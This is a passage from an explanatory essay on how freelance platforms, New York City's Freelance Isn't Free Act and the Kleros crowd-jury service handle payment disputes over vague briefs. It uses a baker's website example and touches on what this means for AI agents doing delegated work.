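No freelancer in the study described a conflict with a client over AI. They expected an unhappy client to end the contract or demand a refund. Most said they would accept this or, at most, file a dispute with little hope that the platform would side with them. The paper's discussion section puts this more strongly, as a report that platforms favour clients, but the interviews are evidence only of what freelancers expect platforms to do. The study therefore measures a mismatch in expectations, not how often jobs fail. Many such mismatches would never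 reach a dispute record, because the client would have to discover them first.

### Kinds of omitted requirement

A client checking a brief for gaps might look for six kinds of requirement: purpose, audience, format, quality level, forbidden methods and rights. None of these studies uses exactly this list, and the evidence is stronger for some items than for others.

| Kind | A question the baker's brief leaves open | Evidence that clients omit it |
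|---|---|---|
| Quality level | How fast must the pages load? | Strong. Wu and Quinn found it in their checklist, McInnis and colleagues in workers' complaints |
| Format | Does the baker want a running website or a folder of files? | Good. Nouri and colleagues found it in many descriptions, and Vaz and colleagues report complaints |
| Forbidden methods | May the freelancer use AI to write the text? | Good, but only for AI use, from Hwang and colleagues |
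| Purpose | Is the form meant to bring in orders or just to answer questions about cakes? | Thin. A few remarks by participants in the TopCoder study |
| Audience | Do most customers order on a phone? | Thin. Also remarks from the TopCoder study |
| Rights | May the baker go on using the fonts and icons after the job? | None in these studies |

Mechanical Turk workers discussed who owns rejected work. Amazon's terms openly state the rule on ownership, so the argument is about whether that rule is fair.

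The evidence on whether workers need to know a task's purpose may be thin because of the kind of work researchers have studied. Wu and Quinn advise clients to design small tasks so that workers need to understand only the task itself. Someone labelling photos can do a good job without knowing what the labels are for. On a larger job, the purpose can settle questions that the brief does not cover. A freelancer or AI agent that knows the form is supposed to bring in cake orders has a reason to check that the orders reach the baker.

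The evidence also supports a kind of gap not listed in the table, which is missing tools and materials. The unmentioned Ethereum wallet is an example, and Nouri and colleagues found unspecified resources in a quarter to a half of descriptions. These gaps are usually less dangerous because the work stops until someone fills them. A freelancer who lacks the password for the baker's web hosting has to ask for it, whereas one who doesn't know how fast the pages must load can finish the whole site and learn of the requirement only when the baker refuses to pay.

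### Do longer instructions help?

There is some evidence that clients could solve most of these problems by writing more. Gefen and colleagues studied an outsourcing marketplace and found that projects with longer descriptions were more likely to end in payment. Gadiraju and colleagues also found that longer descriptions went with slightly higher clarity ratings, but this result came from a weak model that predicted ratings from many features at once. Its average error of 0.40 points is about what one would get by guessing the average rating every time.

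Nouri and colleagues found no such link between length and clarity, though they used the same collection of tasks. When they classified descriptions as clear or unclear by length alone, they were right 62% of the time, less than the 72% they would have got by calling every description clear. The results may conflict because Nouri and colleagues first removed near-copies. Three clients had posted about 2,800 of the 7,100 tasks in the earlier study, and those clients' habits could easily have produced the link.

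Wu and Quinn ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Workers had to find information in a picture and enter a shortened web address. The researchers wrote eight versions of the instructions. One ignored all seven pieces of standard advice, and each of the others followed just one. Fifteen workers completed each version.

The version that explained the grounds for acceptance and rejection had 199 words, while the others averaged about 90. Workers who looked at it were 45 percentage points less likely to take the task than those who looked at the version that ignored all the advice, and accuracy was about the same. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, but a passage about rejection might also have put workers off, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the comments McInnis and colleagues collected,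 in which workers said they wanted clear standards.

The most common mistake was entering the full web address when the instructions asked for a short one. Compared with the least accurate version, workers were 50 percentage points more accurate when the instructions named a tool for shortening addresses, and 40 points more accurate when they gave an example. Neither version was significantly better than the one that followed none of the advice, but with so few workers, only a gap of more than 32 points would have been significant. The experiment suggests but doesn't prove that a few words about the step people get wrong help more than a hundred words elsewhere in the instructions. *Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment* describes a tool based on a similar idea, which checks clients' drafts for eight common flaws before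 they post them.

The drop in takers probably matters little for AI agents, which do not browse a list of jobs and skip the long ones. But the client still has to spend time writing and think of the missing requirement. An example may help more here than a longer list of rules. If the baker wrote, "When Anna orders a birthday cake, I get an email with her name, the cake and the date", the brief would include the email requirement, because describing one order from start to finish makes the baker say where it ends up.

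## A platform's dispute team and the acceptance rules of two marketplaces

When a client and freelancer disagree about who should pay for a gap in a brief, the first outsider to look at the dispute is often someone who works for the platform. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta studied these people between 2017 and 2019 at a large Californian marketplace, which they call PLATFORM, for remote work such as web and app development. They interviewed 14 people there, eight of whom handled disputes or managed those who did. They also sat in on 14 meetings and read the dispute team's instructions and chat messages.

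The head of disputes worked with two managers and 28 dispute handlers, whom PLATFORM had recruited from its own marketplace. It paid the handlers by the hour and set each a target of 40 cases a week. In a 40-hour week that is an hour per case, enough time to read a brief and some messages but not to inspect much software.

### How a case moved through PLATFORM

Suppose the baker from the earlier example had hired through PLATFORM, and the freelancer wanted the unpaid $300. The freelancer would have described the complaint in an online dispute centre, where the baker could accept or reject it. If the baker rejected it, the software would have picked a handler at random.

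The handler began with three eligibility checks: whether there was any sign of fraud, such as a freelancer charging for work and delivering nothing; whether the freelancer had complained within 30 days; and whether the contract was above the $50 minimum for mediation. The baker's job would have passed all three.

Handlers could log in to users' accounts. One described looking at the job, reading every message between the client and freelancer, and checking how much the client had spent on the marketplace and how the client had treated other freelancers. The person handling the baker's case would have had the brief, the attached menu and the irritable messages, and might have noticed within minutes that nobody had mentioned email.

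After noticing the gap, the handler did not rule on it but spent up to 30 days guiding the two sides to an agreement. The handler worked in a chat window with a private tab for each side and a shared tab, and used standard messages because the reasons for disputes were fairly consistent. Handlers described looking for "the middle ground". In the baker's case, that might mean that the freelancer adds email delivery and gets the full $300, or leaves the form as it is and takes $200.

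If the two sides still disagreed, the handler could recommend a result, which either side could reject. The last resort was arbitration, and the client, the freelancer and PLATFORM each paid a third of the cost.

This process didn't require anyone to find out why the baker's inbox was empty. That makes sense if the aim is to end disputes cheaply, but a compromise would take part of the fee from the freelancer who did everything in the brief and stored the orders in the control panel, and would let the one who faked the form keep part of it.

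### Why hourly disputes could end in a decision

Handlers had more power over hourly contracts. If mediation failed, they could order a full or partial refund or, if it seemed possible, completion of the work. They also had better evidence in these cases, because PLATFORM's software tracked the freelancer's keystrokes and took a screenshot about every ten minutes. One manager said these records kept a case from turning into one person's word against another's. The team also had policies on matters such as how much low-activity time a freelancer could bill.

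The records are good evidence of whether the freelancer worked the billed hours, but much weaker evidence of whether the work was any good. If the baker had paid by the hour, screenshots of someone building an order form for two hours would justify two hours' pay, even if the form discarded every order.

Upwork's current rules for hourly contracts completely separate disputes about hours from complaints about quality. Upwork's *How to file a dispute about a freelancer's hours* says that clients cannot file a dispute over the quality of the work. They can only talk to the freelancer or ask for a refund. If a client disputes the hours, a specialist reviews the time log and aims to decide within one business day. The conditions in Upwork's *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers* all concern the log and the account. For example, the screenshots must show relevant activity, the freelancer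 must have described the work in short notes, and the hours must stay within the weekly limit.

The same distinction applies to an AI agent that keeps a log of its actions. The log can show that the agent wrote code for a form and pressed "Send" to test it, but someone still has to check the inbox to learn whether an order reaches the baker.

### Were the dispute handlers neutral?

Corporaal and Lehdonvirta conclude that PLATFORM handled disputes neutrally. They compare it with a temporary staffing agency they call BRICK, which placed workers with similar skills in clients' offices. At BRICK, most disputes went to account managers, who earned commission on what their clients spent. These managers often acted after hearing only the client's side. One described cases where the client was at fault but the worker still had to leave. BRICK's HR manager interviewed both sides only in major disputes,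 such as those involving a possible breach of the law, and the agency rarely classed a dispute as major.

PLATFORM's handlers had less reason to take sides. They had no earlier relationship with either party, earned no commission, and followed a fixed procedure. PLATFORM charged both clients and freelancers and wanted to keep both. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta argue that this structure, rather than the mere presence of an outsider, made neutrality possible.

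The argument about incentives is convincing, but the study has little evidence about how disputes were decided. Corporaal and Lehdonvirta interviewed the people who handled disputes, not the clients and freelancers, and they do not report how often each side got the money. People whose job requires neutrality tend to describe themselves as neutral. Even so, one manager admitted that new handlers were inclined to side with the person spending money. One handler often thought about freelancers in poor countries, for whom $10 could buy a day's food. The first sympathy favors clients and the second favors freelancers, but nobody measured whether they cancelled out.

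The same manager pointed out that on PLATFORM's forum, losing clients accused the platform of favouring freelancers, and losing freelancers accused it of favouring clients. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because some losers on both sides would complain even if clients won 80% of the cases they should have lost. In *Navigating Disputes in the Gig Economy*, a summary for general readers, Corporaal (2024) writes that neutral, formal systems tend to produce fairer outcomes. This claim goes beyond the study, which observed procedures at two firms that also differed in many other ways. At BRICK, the researchers interviewed only three people who handled disputes.

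Many freelancers see disputes differently from the handlers. Freelancers Union (2026) reports complaints from freelancers that they have limited ability to start a dispute on a platform, cannot afford arbitration, and may get a bad review afterward. The freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed about AI use also had little hope that a platform would side with them. These reports are biased in the opposite direction from the handlers' accounts, since people who are satisfied with a dispute have less reason to talk about it. Some clients also feel badly treated. In an Upwork forum thread that includes posts by Ashutosh N (2020), a later poster who appears to be a client accused the mediator of ignoring days of collected evidence and proposing that the freelancer get more money than they had sought.

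The two accounts need not conflict, because a handler can treat both sides alike under rules that favour one of them. On Upwork, for instance, the client gets the escrowed money if neither side pays for arbitration. A client who knows that the freelancer cannot afford the fee can therefore sit through a fair mediation and wait for the money. Complaints that outcomes favour clients may accurately describe such rules even if every handler is impartial. Testing this would require figures on outcomes, separated into agreements, defaults and rulings, and PLATFORM has published none.

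### Upwork's current rules

Upwork advises freelancers on fixed-price contracts to have the client update the milestone if the project changes, because its payment protection covers only work that matches the milestone description. If the baker had written in a message halfway through, "I'll need the orders by email", the freelancer might have read and even answered it, but the milestone would still have described a form and a thank-you message. A mediator would probably see the baker's message, but the baker and the freelancer could then also argue about whether the message or the milestone counts.

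Once the freelancer files a dispute, the baker has five days to answer. Upwork then typically proposes a resolution within two days, and each side has two days to accept it. If either side rejects it or stays silent, they have seven days to agree to arbitration and pay the fee. If everyone uses the full time, the fee is due about 16 days after the filing.

If the baker said nothing for fourteen days after delivery, that would count as acceptance, but a freelancer who doesn't respond can also lose money. According to Upwork's *How to get a refund of a deposit you've paid*, a client who wants escrowed money back ends the contract and requests a refund. If the freelancer does not respond within seven days, Upwork returns the money. A freelancer who finished the baker's site and then was away for a week could lose the whole $300.

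#### What has changed at Upwork

Upwork has changed who pays for arbitration and who conducts it. Mohamed Amine B (2021) quoted an Upwork mediator's message about a case before the American Arbitration Association, in which the client, the freelancer and Upwork were to split the fee equally, at $291 each. Upwork now uses Brief and contributes to the fee only if the contract is worth more than $20,000. It gives the fee in the email that offers arbitration, not on its help page, so a freelancer cannot easily find out before taking a job what it would cost to defend the payment.

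Mediation also seems to have become faster. Upwork's *2020 Terms of Service Updates* (2020) set a goal of resolving disputes within 21 days. A proposal within two days leaves less time to test a website or ask a second question.

More recent changes are smaller. ConductAtlas records an update on July 20, 2026, under which a client who pays several milestones at once makes a separate payment for each, with separate dispute rights, and cannot dispute a bonus. Under another July change, a due date in a job post on Upwork Now, a trial service for faster hiring, is only informational unless the signed contract repeats it. Here again, a client could write down a requirement and still not have it count. ConductAtlas lists no change to the 14-day review or the arbitration defaults between May and July 2026. However, it summarizes the changes rather than quoting Upwork's wording, so its log is useful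 for deciding what to check but is not proof.

### Freelancer.com's current rules

Freelancer.com, the marketplace that absorbed vWorker, also holds the client's money while the freelancer works. Under its *User Agreement*, last modified on June 5, 2025, the money goes back to the client if, for about six months, neither side gives instructions or opens a dispute and the client does not log in. Different terms apply if either the client or the freelancer lives in California, because the state regulates such payments as escrow. The freelancer can then request payment and receives the money if the client does not respond within 14 days.

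If a client doesn't respond after receiving a website, a freelancer in San Diego can therefore be paid for it, while the client of a freelancer in Lisbon can get a refund for the same work. The freelancer in Lisbon can prevent the refund by opening a dispute, but has to know to do so.

*Dispute Resolution Service* describes the four stages of a dispute on Freelancer.com. In the first, one side files a claim and waits for the other to accept or challenge it. The second is negotiation. The third begins when one side pays the arbitration fee, and it is the last chance to settle or submit evidence. In the fourth, after both have paid, Freelancer.com's dispute team issues a final verdict. Most stages have a time limit, and a side that misses one loses automatically.

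According to *Freelancer Fees and Charges*, either side can move a dispute to paid arbitration four days after a client files it, or 14 days after a freelancer does. The other side then has four days to pay the arbitration fee, and loses the dispute if it does not. The fee is $5 or 5% of the disputed amount, whichever is greater, and the winner gets it back.

Another site, Loadshift, has a nearly identical process, and its *Milestone Dispute Resolution Policy* gives a better idea of what such a team looks at. Staff decide from the evidence each side submits, the project description and the correspondence, usually within 48 hours. They may also download and test files, programs and websites. If Freelancer.com's team did this for the baker, it could submit a test order and see whether it arrived. Freelancer.com reserves the right to test uploaded files and websites, but its agreement mentions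 this in connection with fraud, compliance and risk rather than ordinary disputes.

Some verdicts may have little to do with the work. A user who breaks Freelancer.com's code of conduct during a dispute, for instance by threatening the other side, may lose automatically, even if they were right about the deliverable.

The two marketplaces treat inaction as follows.

| Who fails to act | Upwork | Freelancer.com |
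|---|---|---|
| The client, after the freelancer submits work | The freelancer gets the money after 14 days | The client gets it back after about six months, or the freelancer gets it after 14 days in California cases |
| The client, after the freelancer opens a dispute | The freelancer gets the money after five days | The freelancer gets the money when the deadline passes |
| The freelancer, after the client demands the money back | The client gets the money after seven days | The client gets the money when the deadline passes |
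| One side, when the arbitration fee is due | The side that paid gets the money | The side that paid gets the money |
| Both sides, when the arbitration fee is due | The client gets the money | The client gets it in California cases, and elsewhere the dispute can stay open |

These defaults prevent a client from keeping a freelancer waiting forever by ignoring messages, and prevent a freelancer from doing the same to a client who wants a refund. But each one moves money without anyone looking at the deliverable.

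### The baker's $300 under both sets of rules

If the baker's case reached an Upwork arbitrator, the milestone description would probably matter most. It asks for a form for ordering cakes and a thank-you message. A form that stores orders in the control panel arguably meets that description. A form that sends orders to the top address on the menu is harder to judge, because the brief referred to the menu, which had two addresses. A form that sends nothing should fail, because customers couldn't order cakes with it. But the arbitrator would have to test it or take the baker's word, since a screenshot of the thank-you message would look the same for all three forms.

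Neither the baker nor the freelancer can be sure of winning, so both have to decide whether a ruling is worth the fee. Suppose that arbitration on Upwork costs each side $200 (an invented figure, lower than the $291 of 2021), that the arbitrator awards the whole $300 to one side, and that neither side gets its fee back after a ruling.

A freelancer with a 60% chance of winning $300 would receive $180 on average (0.6 × $300) from a ruling that costs $200, for an average loss of $20. If the baker is certain to pay the fee too, the freelancer should therefore give up, despite having the better case. Paying for a ruling would make the freelancer money on average only if the chance of winning were more than two in three.

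The calculation changes if the baker might not pay the fee. An Upwork moderator confirmed in a thread started by Chanika D (2020) that if only one side pays, that side receives the escrowed money and a refund of its fee. The table shows what the freelancer can expect to gain or lose by paying the fee, compared with walking away with nothing. The last column uses Freelancer.com's $15 fee, which the winner gets back.

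| Freelancer's chance of winning a ruling | Upwork, baker certain to pay | Upwork, baker pays half the time | Freelancer.com, baker certain to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$70 | +$185 | +$269 |
| 60% | −$20 | +$140 | +$174 |
| 30% | −$110 | +$95 | +$80 |

Under these assumptions, a freelancer's result on Upwork depends most on whether the baker is willing to spend $200. A freelancer with a bad case does better against a baker who may back down than a freelancer with an excellent case does against a baker who will not.

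Suppose instead that the freelancer faked the form and has already paid the fee, and the baker estimates a 60% chance of convincing the arbitrator. The baker would lose $20 on average by also paying the fee, so should let the freelancer have the $300. The platform then records the dispute as a win for the freelancer, even though the form was faked.

People are less likely to back down when the brief is ambiguous. If the freelancer puts the chance of winning at 60% and the baker puts the chance of defeating the claim at 70%, both think they have the better case. One of them is too optimistic, but a vague brief gives both some support. The baker expects to gain $10 by paying, and so pays. In the forum thread *Dispute arbitration, where Freelancers lose*, a user warned that some clients call the freelancer's bluff.

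Settling is often better still. If Upwork's mediator proposes $150 each, a freelancer who is certain to win, and certain that the baker will fight, should accept, because winning would bring in $300 and cost $200, leaving only $100. An adviser who considered only the merits of the case would recommend rejecting the offer.

### What it costs to judge a small job

Freelancers on Upwork have faced similar choices. Sandeep K (2020) had a fixed-price contract with milestones of $75, $75 and $150. The client approved the first two and refused to pay for the third. Sandeep K had about $119 at stake, faced a non-refundable fee of $291, and saw no option but to refund the last payment. Chanika D was in a dispute over less than $100 and asked how a freelancer could be expected to pay $291 for that. Mohamed Amine B wanted $100 in mediation and the client offered $50, so they would have spent $582 between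 them to settle a difference of $50.

These accounts are one-sided, so they aren't reliable evidence of how common such cases are. They do show that, because of the fee, even a freelancer with a perfect case would have lost money by taking a claim as small as $100 to a ruling.

Other cases ended in the freelancer's favour without a ruling. Jeff C (2021) paid for arbitration but the client did not, so Upwork released the escrow and promised to return the fee. A user called G T reported the same result in Chanika D's thread. These payments are not evidence that either freelancer's work was good.

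Reading a brief, going through the messages and opening a website takes about as long for a $100 job as for a $1,000 one, so judging small jobs is expensive relative to their price. With the assumed fee of $200, a freelancer certain to win would break even on a $200 job if the client also paid. The average job in Jørgensen's vWorker data cost $146.

Platforms have avoided this problem in several ways. PLATFORM settled disputes over contracts worth less than $50 by paying both sides. Freelancer.com charges a small fee and has its own staff decide disputes. According to Workana's *What is arbitration and how can it be resolved?*, that marketplace charges $10 for arbitration and has its staff compare what the client requested with what the freelancer delivered. But for projects worth up to $30, it automatically gives half the money to each side.

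A low fee also has a drawback. If the fee is $15 and the winner gets it back, contesting the baker's $300 is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above about 5%. This protects freelancers with good cases, but it also encourages weak claims, and a team that has to judge more cases for less money each will presumably spend less time on each one.

The problem could be worse for work by AI agents, which may cost a few cents to produce but can still take a person half an hour to check properly. A client who skips the check because the job was so cheap in effect accepts the work by silence, although no platform rule imposes this.

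### Why payment is weak evidence of good work

The baker's freelancer could receive the $300 on Upwork in at least six ways. The baker might test the form properly and approve it, or press "Send", see the thank-you message and approve it. The baker might forget about the site for 14 days, overlook the dispute notice for five days, or decide against paying for arbitration. An arbitrator might also rule for the freelancer. Payment is good evidence that the orders arrive only in the first case, or in the last if the arbitrator tested the form and the description required orders to arrive.

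In an invented example, 100 bakers order similar websites, and 20 of them get a form that fails to deliver orders. The 80 with working forms all pay. Of the other 20, ten don't check their inbox before the review period ends, so they pay too. The remaining ten refuse, but five of them later drop the dispute because of the arbitration fee. So 95 freelancers get paid, and 15 of them delivered a broken form. Knowing that a freelancer got paid lowers the chance of a broken form from 20% to only about 16%.

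Refunds are no more reliable as evidence of bad work. The client gets the money if a freelancer misses a seven-day deadline, cannot afford arbitration or gives in to avoid a bad review.

A platform could record whether each payment resulted from an approval, a timeout, a settlement, an unpaid fee or a ruling, since it already has that information. Without such records, anyone who collects paid freelance jobs as examples of good work to train or test an AI agent would have to check the deliverables again.

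## Freelancers' complaints to New York City

Freelancers can go unpaid even when the client has no complaint about the work. Some clients run out of money, and others pay everyone late. If most disputes start this way, John Rudikoff, the Freelancers Union lawyer, is wrong to blame most of them on vagueness, and fuller briefs would prevent few of them.

New York City's records offer a partial check. Since May 2017, the Freelance Isn't Free Act has let freelancers complain to the city about clients who don't pay. In the cases the city and the courts describe, the freelancer typically worked first and then waited for the money. By contrast, the baker in the earlier example had to put $300 into escrow before work began, so a lack of cash could not explain that dispute. New York's complaints therefore probably involve more clients who cannot pay than Upwork disputes do.

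### What the Act requires

The Act covers most self-employed people, although the law firm Winston & Strawn notes that it excludes sales representatives, lawyers and medical providers. A client, which the Act calls a "hiring party", must put a contract in writing if it is worth $800 or more, alone or combined with the freelancer's other work for that client in the previous 120 days. The client must pay by the agreed date or, if there is none, within 30 days of the work's completion. These deadlines also apply to smaller jobs and spoken agreements. According to National Law Review's *Freelance Isn't Free*, a statewide version took effect on August 28, 2024.

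The New York City Office of Labor Policy & Standards' *Navigation Program Guide For Freelance Workers* lists what a written contract must contain: names and addresses, an itemized list of services, their value, the rate and method of payment, and the payment date. The list does not include quality, file formats or grounds for rejecting the work. The baker's $300 website would fall below the $800 threshold. Even at $800, "five-page website with order form" would probably be enough to itemize the services, and the contract would set the price and payment date without mentioning email.

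### How the city handles a complaint

Only freelancers can file, so a baker who paid a freelancer for an order form that doesn't work could not use this procedure. Freelancers have two years to complain, and they must describe the terms of the job and sign a statement that the facts are true. A trained city employee, called a navigator, then explains their options. Navigators can help with court forms and suggest lawyers, but they cannot give legal advice or negotiate a settlement.

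The New York City Administrative Code's *Complaint procedure; jurisdiction of commissioner* sets out the procedure. The city sends the client a notice by certified mail, and the client has 20 days to reply. The client must either prove that it has paid in full or explain why it has not. The city forwards the reply to the freelancer, who can then go to court. If the client ignores the notice, the court will presume that the client broke the law unless the client proves otherwise. A freelancer who wins a claim for non-payment can recover twice the unpaid amount, plus legal fees.

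The city does not rule on who is right. The Appellate Division, First Department, quoted a city official in *Joseph Chen, Inc. v Romona Keveza Collection LLC* (2025) who said that legal questions about particular cases are for the courts. The court held a bridal company liable to a photographer and a model, partly because the company had not replied formally to the city's notices. A freelancer can therefore win without anyone judging the work, as on Upwork.

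### What the complaint figures measure

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *5-Year Report on NYC's Freelance Isn't Free Act* (2023) covers fiscal years 2019 to 2023, when freelancers filed 2,542 complaints. Unlawful payment practices, such as late payment or non-payment, were alleged in 2,184 complaints, the lack of a written contract in 264, and retaliation in 212. Some complaints alleged more than one violation. The jobs were worth much more than those on vWorker. Among payment complaints with a known contract value, the median was between $2,500 and $3,000.

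The first year's complaints were similar. *Demanding Rights in an On-Demand Economy* (Krinsky, Maxwell and Rawlinson, 2018) counted 264 complaints (by coincidence, the same number as the later complaints about missing contracts). About 98% alleged a payment violation and 8% a refusal to provide a written contract.

Most of these complaints allege non-payment, but the figures don't show why the clients didn't pay, so they can't show how many of the disputes vagueness caused. If the baker had hired the freelancer directly and refused to pay because no orders arrived, the freelancer would have alleged an unlawful payment practice. The city would have put the complaint in the same category whether the brief was vague, the freelancer had faked the form or the baker had no money.

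The 264 complaints about missing contracts don't show how many briefs were vague either, since a signed contract can describe the work poorly and a client can email a detailed brief without a contract. The count probably also misses many jobs without contracts, because freelancers have little reason to complain about that alone. In *Provenzano v Orwel*, Li (2024) explains that a freelancer who sues only over a missing contract must prove they asked for one before starting work, and can win only $250.

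#### How many freelancers got their money?

In the first year, 61% of freelancers who reported payment violations received money within 90 days. Among those who received anything, 90% got the full amount they had claimed. In Freelancers Union's *How to file a nonpayment claim* (2018), a city outreach officer mistakenly applied the 90% figure to all freelancers who complained.

For the next five years, 773 freelancers, 30% of those who complained, told the city they had received payments totaling $2.9 million. Many others never reported an outcome, so the true share is probably higher. In a voluntary survey, 49% of respondents had received all or some of the money, but only 263 people answered.

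The survey also goes out within six months after the city forwards the client's reply or reports that there was none. According to the city's guide, most courts rarely reach a judgment in less than a year, although small claims can take a few months. Some cases may therefore have been undecided at the time of the survey, which may partly explain why 31 of the 42 respondents who went to court had received nothing.

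The latest totals are hard to compare with these, presumably because the department has counted recoveries in different ways. Levine (2026), in *Remarks as Prepared*, said the department had closed more than 4,300 cases and recovered over $3.5 million since 2017. Subtracting the amounts in the two earlier reports leaves about $330,000 for the remaining three years or so. But the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Freelance Isn't Free Act* page lists a single settlement of $528,817 in February 2026.

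### Clients' reasons are not counted

The clients' replies would be the most useful evidence, since the law requires clients who haven't paid to explain why. Clients answered 74% of the city's notices, at about the same rate for contracts of up to $1,000 as for those above $10,000. Some of their 1,568 replies to complaints about payment presumably included proof of payment, but the rest should contain the reasons that vWorker's data lacked.

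Neither of the city's reports includes a count of these reasons. The New York City Administrative Code requires the city to record whether a client replied, along with the client's identity, the freelancer's occupation and the value of the contract, but it does not require a tally of the reasons clients gave. The published figures therefore don't show how many of the clients who replied had complained about the work.

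The few case notes the city has published are of little help. In one, a graphic designer read her client's reply and wrote back that she would seek double damages in small claims court. The client sent about $1,400 within the hour. The department does not report what the client had written.

The client may have had a serious objection despite paying quickly, because double damages discourage even clients with good objections from going to court. Paying at once costs the client $1,400, while losing in court costs $2,800 plus any legal fees. Even without the fees, fighting saves money on average only if the client has a better than even chance of winning. A client who believed the design was poor but had nothing in writing to prove it might well pay.

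The first-year figures on how cases ended have the same problem. Of the freelancers who got paid, 77% received the money after the city notified the client, and 2% after filing a lawsuit. The clients who paid after the city's notice may have just needed a reminder, or they may have dropped a real argument about quality because pursuing it was too risky.

Freelancers who complain are also unrepresentative of freelancers as a whole. Krinsky and colleagues estimated that more than 150,000 New York freelancers a year experience late payment or non-payment, and that fewer than two in 1,000 complained to the city in the first year. Those who did were younger and better educated than the city's other freelancers. About 72% worked in arts and entertainment and only 4% in computer occupations, so the complaints are poor evidence about disputes over software. Freelancers who know their work was bad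 may also choose not to complain, which would make quality disputes look rarer than they are.

### Companies that pay many freelancers late

The best evidence that non-payment can have little to do with the brief comes from companies with many unpaid freelancers. Levine said that Splashlight, a production company, fulfilled fewer than 20% of its freelance contracts on time. The city obtained payments for 350 freelancers. Bad deliverables could explain this only if Splashlight was unhappy with most of its freelancers' work. It is much more likely that the company habitually paid late or was short of cash.

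The city had earlier sued L'Officiel USA, a media company, after more than 20 complaints from writers, photographers, illustrators and other freelancers. The company agreed to pay 41 freelancers more than $275,000, double what it owed them, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Announces Settlement With Media Company L'Officiel USA* (2023). Mediaite's *Buzzfeed 'Displayed a Pattern of Disrespect' to Freelancers* describes another settlement that also required penalties for late payment.

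These cases show that some companies pay late regardless of the work, but not how many of the other complaints have the same cause. The city sues over patterns of violations, so its lawsuits involve companies that failed to pay many people. Since the city records the name of every client, it could publish what share of complaints concern clients with several unpaid freelancers. A high share would suggest that clients' payment habits cause more complaints than misunderstandings about particular jobs do.

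### Reasons clients gave in court

Court rulings describe clients' reasons in more detail. In *StClair v Sansal*, Marcus (2021) ruled on a claim by a consultant whose written contract with a company called Homepeople paid $6,500 a month. The company missed a payment of $3,250 in February 2020 and did not answer the city's notice. At the trial, its president said that an expected investment had never arrived and that the consultant's work had been unsatisfactory. The judge found no evidence for the complaint about his work and did not believe it, because the company had kept employing him. The consultant won $6,500.

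This case shows how the unpublished replies could mislead a researcher counting the reasons for disputes. If Homepeople had answered the city and mentioned only the bad work, the researcher would have recorded a dispute about quality. To count accurately, the researcher would have to compare each reply with the messages the client sent when the work arrived.

*Whitfield v Law Enforcement Empls. Benevolent Assn. (LEEBA)* (Lebovits, 2025) dealt with two different disputes between the same people. A union whose funds the city had seized hired a freelancer to work on its website, then told him after he started that payment would have to wait. He won $21,827, three times the value of the work, because the union had paid late and had not given him a written contract. A fuller description of the website would not have made the union pay any sooner.

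The freelancer also wanted payment for paralegal work, but the union's president said the union had never hired him for it. The judge left that question for later proceedings. A written list of services could have settled the question at the start.

In *Provenzano v Orwel*, the client accepted the freelancer's edits to a doctoral thesis and disputed only the price. The freelancer said they had agreed on $1,000 a week, while the client said $2,000 in total. The judge found the spoken agreement too unclear to enforce. She still awarded the freelancer another $5,917, an amount the client had once offered, because it would have been unfair for the client to benefit from the work without paying more. The dispute was about vagueness in Rudikoff's sense, but a better description of the editing would not have prevented it.

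A Canadian payment dispute seems to have been about more than an unclear brief. According to Daily Hive's *B.C. marketing specialist involved in legal fight with business owner*, a freelancer said her client had hired her to build a new website, and the client said he had only wanted changes to the old one. They had no written agreement. When she asked for payment, he replied that he could not yet afford it, and later that he would pay once his customers had paid him. The tribunal found that these messages did not support his claim that she had failed to do the work.

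A vague brief may therefore be an excuse for not paying rather than the cause. A client who is short of money can use an unclear agreement to argue that the freelancer failed to do something. Clearer terms would make that argument harder to win, but the client would still be short of money.

The client had money trouble in three of these four cases. Four rulings are too few to show how common that is, especially since clients with convincing complaints about quality may be more likely to settle before trial.

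### What a fuller brief could prevent

The disputes in New York's records call for different remedies, and only some of these involve the description of the work.

| Reason the freelancer goes unpaid | What would help most |
|---|---|
| The client has no money | Escrow or payment in advance |
| The client pays everyone late | Penalties for late payment |
| They disagree about the price | A written price |
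| They disagree about whether the client ordered the work | A written list of services |
| The work lacks something the client expected but never mentioned | A fuller brief or a clarification question |
| The freelancer ignored a clear instruction | A test before acceptance |
| The client invents a fault | Evidence that the work meets the brief |

Rudikoff's claim is most plausible if "vagueness" includes unclear prices, dates and lists of services. New York's records include disputes over these, and the written contracts the Act requires should prevent some of them. The records contain no comparable evidence about implicit requirements, such as the baker's expectation of getting orders by email, so we can't tell from them whether such gaps cause most disputes.

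The first two rows of the table are mostly irrelevant to AI agents, because an agent's work doesn't get worse when a client pays late. Anyone who uses freelance disputes to estimate how often short instructions fail should remove those cases first. In New York, that would mean reading a random sample of the clients' replies alongside the contracts and earlier messages, to check whether the client objected to the work before the freelancer asked for the money or only afterward.

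## Crowd juries for disputed work

New York City does not rule on whether a freelancer's work was good, and hiring an arbitrator to decide that rarely makes sense for a $300 website. Kleros, an online dispute service, offers a cheaper ruling by giving the case to a small jury of strangers and paying those who vote with the majority.

Kleros runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls). Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, can hold a client's money in escrow and release it under fixed rules, but they cannot assess the quality of a website. *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) explains how the service gets that judgment from people.

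### How a Kleros jury works

The baker and the freelancer would have to name Kleros in their contract in advance. They would choose a specialised court, the number of jurors and the possible verdicts, such as refunding the baker, paying the freelancer or giving the freelancer another week.

According to *Decentralized justice* (Ast, George and colleagues, 2023), jurors don't have to prove their identity or expertise. Candidates deposit, or "stake", the service's own token, PNK, in a court that suits their skills. Software draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger stakes. Without the stake, one person could open hundreds of free accounts and fill the jury.

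The jurors read both sides' evidence and the court's written policies, then vote. In most courts they submit their votes in coded form and reveal them only after voting closes, so that they can't copy each other. The smart contract then sends the escrowed money to the winner.

Suppose the baker and the freelancer each deposit $30, enough to pay three jurors $10 each, and each juror puts $20 of tokens at risk. (These figures are invented, and Kleros pays fees in ether, Ethereum's currency.) The winner gets the deposit back. The jurors who voted for the winner get the loser's $30 and the tokens staked by any jurors who didn't.

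| What happens | Jurors who voted for the baker | Jurors who voted for the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| All three vote for the baker | +$10 each | None |
| Two vote for the baker and one for the freelancer | +$25 each | −$20 |
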